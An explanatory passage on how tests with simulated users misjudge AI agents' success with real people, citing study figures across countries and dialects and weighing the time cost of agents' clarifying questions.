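Tests with simulated users can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-4o with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With Americans, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts with a simulated user, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five. Some of the second difference may be chance, since the researchers picked those tasks because the agent had failed every attempt.

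Changing the model that played the user also changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, more than the average gain from asking questions on two of the three benchmarks in LHAW. The agent succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulated user predicted the results less accurately for the first group.

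Simulated users are also unaffected by interruptions and answer immediately, however often the agent asks. Pu and colleagues point out that real questions break a person's concentration, hold up the work and can wear down trust, but they left measuring these effects to later research. Accounting for them can change which agent looks better. Suppose each question takes two minutes of the user's time and each failed task takes 20 minutes to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asks six questions per extra success, would use 12 minutes to save 20, while GPT-5.2, which asks 14, would use 28. If each question took four minutes, neither agent's questions would save time overall.
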